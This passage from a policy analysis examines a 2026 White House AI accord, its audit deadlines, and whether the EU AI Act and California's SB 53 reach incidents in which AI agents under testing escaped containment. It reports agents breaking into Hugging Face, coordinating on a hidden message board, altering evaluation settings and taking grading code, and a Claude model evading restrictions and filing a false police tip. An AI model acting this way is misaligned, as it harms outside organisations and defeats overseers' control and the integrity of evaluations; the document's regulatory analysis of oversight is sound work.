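The accord creates no legal duty, though its signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

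At first the accord had no deadlines. The White House task force responsible for carrying it out adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force met the companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and the White House then announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

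The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Two months is quick compared with Korea's guidelines or Europe's standards. The administration was faster because it asked for much less. It set deadlines for companies to produce documents and wrote none of them itself.

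### What will the auditors check against?

The companies write the minimum standards themselves. They agreed in the accord to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices together, and the standards due by 31 January are described as "internal". The task force set the deadline, but neither the accord nor the December announcement contains criteria for what the standards must achieve.

The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This may do little harm, since any audit starts with weeks of agreeing on scope, but it tempts auditors to help write the standards they will later apply.

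An auditor can check whether a control works as the company describes it or whether the control is good enough. The accord calls for the first kind of check. If a company's standard is to review a sample of its agents' activity once a week, an auditor can confirm that staff do so and issue a clean report, even if a dangerous agent needs watching every minute. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they apply accounting rules that the company did not write. AI developers have no such rules yet, and the obvious candidates, the EU code and the NIST drafts, are not part of the accord.

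People who sell audits have complained most strongly about this. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that provides accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her examples are a firm that assesses controls it helped design and a narrow review that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the auditors' own work.

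Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market would protect both the public and careful auditors facing cheaper rivals. The second benefit deserves scrutiny, because accreditation rules modelled on existing audits would favour firms like Schellman and A-LIGN over small research groups that know far more about how models behave. Desai partly concedes this in the commentary, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically qualify for every part of the job. Her main point holds whatever her motive, because, as she says, the accord leaves "independent" undefined.

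*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, had already proposed a more specific answer. It defines an audit as verifying a company's safety claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to confidential information. It also proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. With this scale, "hire an external auditor" could refer to a stated level, and outsiders could compare audits of different companies.

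Anthropic and OpenAI set their own terms for outside evaluators before the White House announced its deadlines. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

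Both arrangements provide strong access by the standard of the January proposal, well beyond its lowest level. People who work inside a company for months can learn things that no short audit would uncover. The arrangements are weaker on the other half of the definition, because the evaluators have no agreed outside standard to judge the company by. The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank cannot choose its examiners, negotiate what they look at or end their posting, and its examiners work for an authority that can order it to change. METR can publish an unfavourable report, which gives it real power when customers and investors read it, but Anthropic does not have to follow its advice.

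OpenAI's terms leave the company more control over timing. It can easily justify asking for a delay when a report describes a security flaw that needs fixing before publication, but less easily when the finding concerns a model due for release the following week. A public limit would settle which delays are reasonable. The EU code sets a limit, normally 30 business days, for independent evaluators who study a model after release.

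The accord allows a company to use either an auditor or an evaluator, so Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that they had met the deadline for hiring one before the White House set it. The other four signatories might then copy those two companies' agreements. Similarly, the first companies to sign the White House commitments in 2023 were largely promising what they already did.

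## AI agents and in-house testing: the 2026 incidents and the reach of the rules

Most of the rules and promises described so far are based on the idea that the danger begins when a model is released. In the summer of 2026 the trouble started before release, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies had signed the EU code and published safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 was in force. But lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered testing, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

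### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn the evaluation's scoring method, not to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's report that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

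Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Claude model reached the internet during a test at Anthropic and attacked three organisations. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes smaller cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip went to the spam folder, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

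### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, so most of its duties begin at set moments in a product's life. Under Article 2(1), it applies to companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put an AI system into service there. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act, so an agent is a system. But the duties that matter most here, on evaluation, reducing systemic risk and security, apply to models. To apply those duties to a model that a company has not yet released, a lawyer must show that it was "placed on the market" in some other way.

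Two definitions and a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act) offer a way:

- A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- A company puts a system into service when it supplies it to someone else for first use, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".
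- Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system, and then puts that system into service, should count as having placed the model on the market.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary first circulated in December 2025, argues that the Act covers much in-house use. Suppose a developer gives its staff in the EU an agent that writes code. The developer has supplied a system for its own use, so it has put the agent into service, even if no customer sees it. Because the agent contains a general-purpose model, Recital 97 treats that model as placed on the market, and the Act's duties for such models apply.

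Pistillo calls the question open, and the argument has weak points. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 also exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that exemption for a model that only sorts the company's invoices, but could hardly claim it for one that helps build the next product. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give the argument some support, because they list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

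Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company builds specially, and uses, "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow, because a general-purpose model that also answers customers' questions has other purposes. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which gets no permanent exemption.

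Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for a line between scientific and product research. REACH treats controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year more lightly than research on products. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, and finding a more efficient way to use AI chips would be product research. He concedes that scale is an unreliable guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific. The EU's data protection law also treats privately funded technological development as scientific research. Even so, a cybersecurity evaluation of a model that a company intends to sell looks more like product research, and the company did not develop the model solely for science, so Article 2(6) probably does not exempt it.

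Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act, and Stanciuc links their doubts to both incidents having happened during tests. Pistillo also accepts that the Act does not cover work before a system's first in-house use. The two sides disagree over whether the agents were already in service when they were tested, which depends on facts that only the companies know.

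Under its last sentence, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but by accident, and it would be odd for a laboratory test to change its legal category because its containment failed. A test that deliberately gives a model live internet access, as some of Anthropic's did until October, is closer to the definition. But the definition describes tests meant to gather data on whether a system complies with the Act, and a company could say that its test had a different purpose.

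Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The code supports her reading, since its signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as one model. If OpenAI tested a new version of a model it already sold, the test was therefore part of the lifecycle of a model that the Act clearly covered.

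| Reading | When the Act would cover the summer's tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) excludes testing | Only if the company had already released the model or put the agent to work in-house | Agents that attack a real company have left the laboratory |
| In-house use puts a system into service | If staff in the EU were already using the same agent | Being tested is not obviously use "for its intended purpose" |
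| Duties cover a model's whole life | If the company already sold a model from the same pre-training run | It is unclear what a company owes before the first release of a wholly new model |

The lifecycle reading seems the strongest of the three for companies that update their models as often as these two do. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said in December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. The Commission would then accuse a company of assessing its model's risks badly, citing the escape as evidence, and would not need to show that the test itself was a regulated activity.

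Whichever reading is right, the Act's territorial scope and the timing of the July break-in also limit its reach. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Article 2 depends on where a company supplies a system or where someone uses it or its output, not on where the damage occurs. An attack on a server in Paris would therefore not bring an American test under the Act unless the attack counted as "output" used in the EU, which is a stretch. The July break-in also happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. EU law bars penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of the conduct, so a fine would probably have to rest on something that continued after that date, such as a failure to correct an inadequate risk assessment.

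### Between development and use

Researchers had warned about in-house AI months before the incidents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the EU Act and code, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal bill, and found three gaps. The rules leave it unclear when in-house use triggers duties. They rely on assessments at fixed points, although in-house systems change continuously. Regulators also cannot find out independently which in-house systems exist or what they can do.

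The AI systems that companies use internally are often riskier than the products built from the same model. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and give them access to code, computing power and other AI systems that no customer would get. Checks at a single point, such as a filter on outputs, can miss behavior that emerges when many systems work together. In the case of the message board at OpenAI, for example, an assessment of one agent would not have revealed what 1,200 of them would do.

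The incidents surprised regulators because of the gap in their information. Under the EU code, a company sends the AI Office its detailed model report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a system the company uses only in-house, the main document is the much more general safety framework. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with drugs, where companies submit trial protocols before testing on people.

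Kwon and Casper's paper does not quite fit the summer's events, however. It defines internal deployment as use of a working system inside the company, and development as the stage before the system is operational. An agent under evaluation does real tasks with real tools, but nobody relies on the results. Much of the writing on in-house AI concerns companies that use a powerful model without telling anyone, whereas the incidents came from testing models before release, which companies are supposed to do. The best argument for keeping some exemption for tests is that it would be perverse to make testing more burdensome than release.

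### California: clear coverage, narrow incidents

California's SB 53 avoids the argument about what counts as a market by covering internal use directly. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Kwon and Casper still find gaps. The law refers to models that a company uses "extensively" in-house but doesn't define the word. The state receives summaries of risk assessments but not the test data behind them, and nobody independently verifies what a company reports.

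The harder question is whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

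Published accounts of the break-in describe no deaths or injuries and no harm near the scale that the law treats as catastrophic, so deception is the only remaining category that could apply.

The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because it was testing its models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive the company. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just did things it had failed to prevent. Coordinating on a hidden message board might qualify, and changing evaluation settings looks like a way around a control. But the state would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could cite METR's finding about motive and argue that agents looking for a scoring method are not obviously likely to kill people. The state could answer that several hundred agents had just attacked a real company without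 human direction, and that the law lists this kind of cyberattack as a route to catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable, so a company deciding in July whether its 15 days had started would have had to guess.

The EU's position is almost the reverse. The code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach does not depend on deaths or a dollar figure, but it is uncertain whether the law behind the code covers tests. OpenAI appears to have reported the Hugging Face break-in anyway. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story about the company notifying the EU under the AI Act. Notifying does not concede that the Act applies, since a careful company might report to be safe, but it suggests that a clear deadline in a voluntary code can prompt a report while the statute's coverage is still disputed.

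California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit relies on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires the state to prove a critical safety incident. The unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek an injunction and civil penalties for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community, and courts can order a defendant to remedy the nuisance. The state has used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint.

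These laws are flexible because they do not mention AI, so a court will have to decide afterward what an adequate test environment would have been in July 2026. In Kaplow's terms, the laws are standards rather than rules, and companies will learn what they require late, through a case against one of them. If the state wins, though, the injunction could include the most specific official instructions on containing agents that any American developer has received.

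The other American laws would have added little. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, but its penalties apply only when a company releases a system externally.

### The AI Office starts asking

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The binding rules for using those powers followed eight days later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how a company must give access to its model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. The Commission set these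 rules before explaining how a developer should isolate a test.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after gaining its powers and several weeks after the break-in. According to Dunya News, more than 30 companies received them, including Chinese developers, and the Commission later asked for more information on transparency and copyright. Constantin reports that the first requests asked about external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

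OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, and sent both companies further questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

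The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on general-purpose models, held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. Its members then contributed questions to the Commission's requests. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the code's safety chapter, and Michèle Finck, a law professor whose article on the Act's research exemption Pistillo cites. This gives the AI Office unusually good advice on the disputed points, although a panel that includes people who helped write the code may be less inclined to find it inadequate.

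On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. No text settling the scope of Article 2 had appeared by then, so the first formal cases may begin before it is clear whether the Act applies.

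### Can a question be guidance?

A request for information has some of the same effects as guidance, although it explains no rule. The Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a formal request, so a company asked whether its models can escape their test environment learns that the AI Office considers containment relevant to compliance. The company will want a better answer next time. Parrillo's interviewees described the same effect in American companies that deal with one regulator for years and treat its hints as instructions.

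The question about what the companies had changed goes further, because a company that has changed nothing must say so in writing. The replies also give the AI Office a list of measures that developers consider feasible, which it could use when revising the code. Company practice might then enter an official text in a new way, after a regulator has questioned it, which is at least better than adopting it unexamined.

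But questions are poor guidance in other respects. They set no standard for compliance, so a company can't tell from them whether an isolated network is enough or whether it also needs someone watching. Only two companies received the detailed questions about containment, and the rest had to rely on speeches and short news items on the Commission's website. A company that did everything the questions implied could not cite them in its defence. By contrast, under the Commission's guidelines, a signatory that follows the code can expect the AI Office to judge it by the code.

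Virkkunen told Reuters that regulators were giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow, according to Dunya News. If officials give this guidance privately, smaller developers and outside evaluators will not benefit, and nobody can check whether all companies receive the same advice.

Formal investigations could eventually produce the missing interpretation. Dickinson would approve of making law this way, because the authority would be deciding a real dispute with known facts instead of guessing about future ones. But the process can be slow, and his own example, computer-crime law, took decades to settle. The Commission could shorten the delay by publishing its reading of Article 2(8) when it opens a case, whatever it later concludes about the two companies.

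### What the existing texts contain on agents

The AI Act does not define an agent, but its definition of an AI system includes agents because it covers machines that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Act's criteria for the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A recital also lists risks from models that copy themselves or train other models. The code goes a little further. It names loss of control as a risk, mentions ecosystems of agents, and requires signatories to report how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models.

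The capability-to-guidance interval for agents therefore depends on what counts as guidance. The first official mentions of agents came about a year before the break-in, but by early December 2026, four months after it, no usable instruction on testing them had appeared. Companies had to work out at least three things for themselves.

**Containment.** The code lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, among its protections against insiders, and it counts the model itself as an insider. These protections are mainly meant to prevent theft or leaks of the model's weights. A sandbox could keep the weights inside the company and still let an agent attack someone else's server, and the code does not set out how to check for this.

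The code also requires tests strong enough to show what a determined attacker could do with a model, which may mean giving the model tools and realistic targets. Greater realism increases the harm an escaped agent can do, but isolating the test reduces what the company learns. The code does not resolve this tradeoff, so officials would have to decide how much realism to give up for safety and under what conditions a test may use the live internet.

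**Monitoring.** The AI Office asked companies how they monitor the use of their models, and the code requires monitoring in general terms. Neither the question nor the code specifies how many of its agents' actions a company must review, how quickly, or whether another AI model may do the reviewing. Anthropic took two months to find the false police tip, a delay that would be hard to defend under almost any deadline, but neither had set one.

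Neither the code nor SB 53 was written to collect minor incidents. The police tip would probably fall below every threshold, although a regulator would want to know that an agent had worked around a restriction to contact the police. American car regulators collected reports of many minor crashes to get this kind of early warning. A similar order for agents could require a company to report every case in which a model acts outside its test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. The AI Office asked for this information once, when it questioned two companies about all containment breaches.

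The companies acted before anyone told them to. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI had already paused some training in August and extended its monitoring to all use of its new model with tools. Anthropic's step is easier to copy because other companies can understand it without detailed instructions. Because it is a suspension, Anthropic will eventually have to decide when tests may go back online. Official guidance would help it decide, and would also help its competitors, who are free to keep their own tests connected in the meantime.

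That text was not close when the AI Act's advisory forum, which represents companies, campaign groups and academics, met on 16 November 2026, 471 days after the duties on general-purpose models began. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office briefed members on recent incidents and on AI that automates AI research. It then asked them to discuss one of two possible subjects for future advice, AI companions or AI agents. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models took about three months from consultation to publication. At that pace, guidelines on agents could not have appeared before mid-February 2027, even if the Commission had opened a consultation on the day of the meeting.
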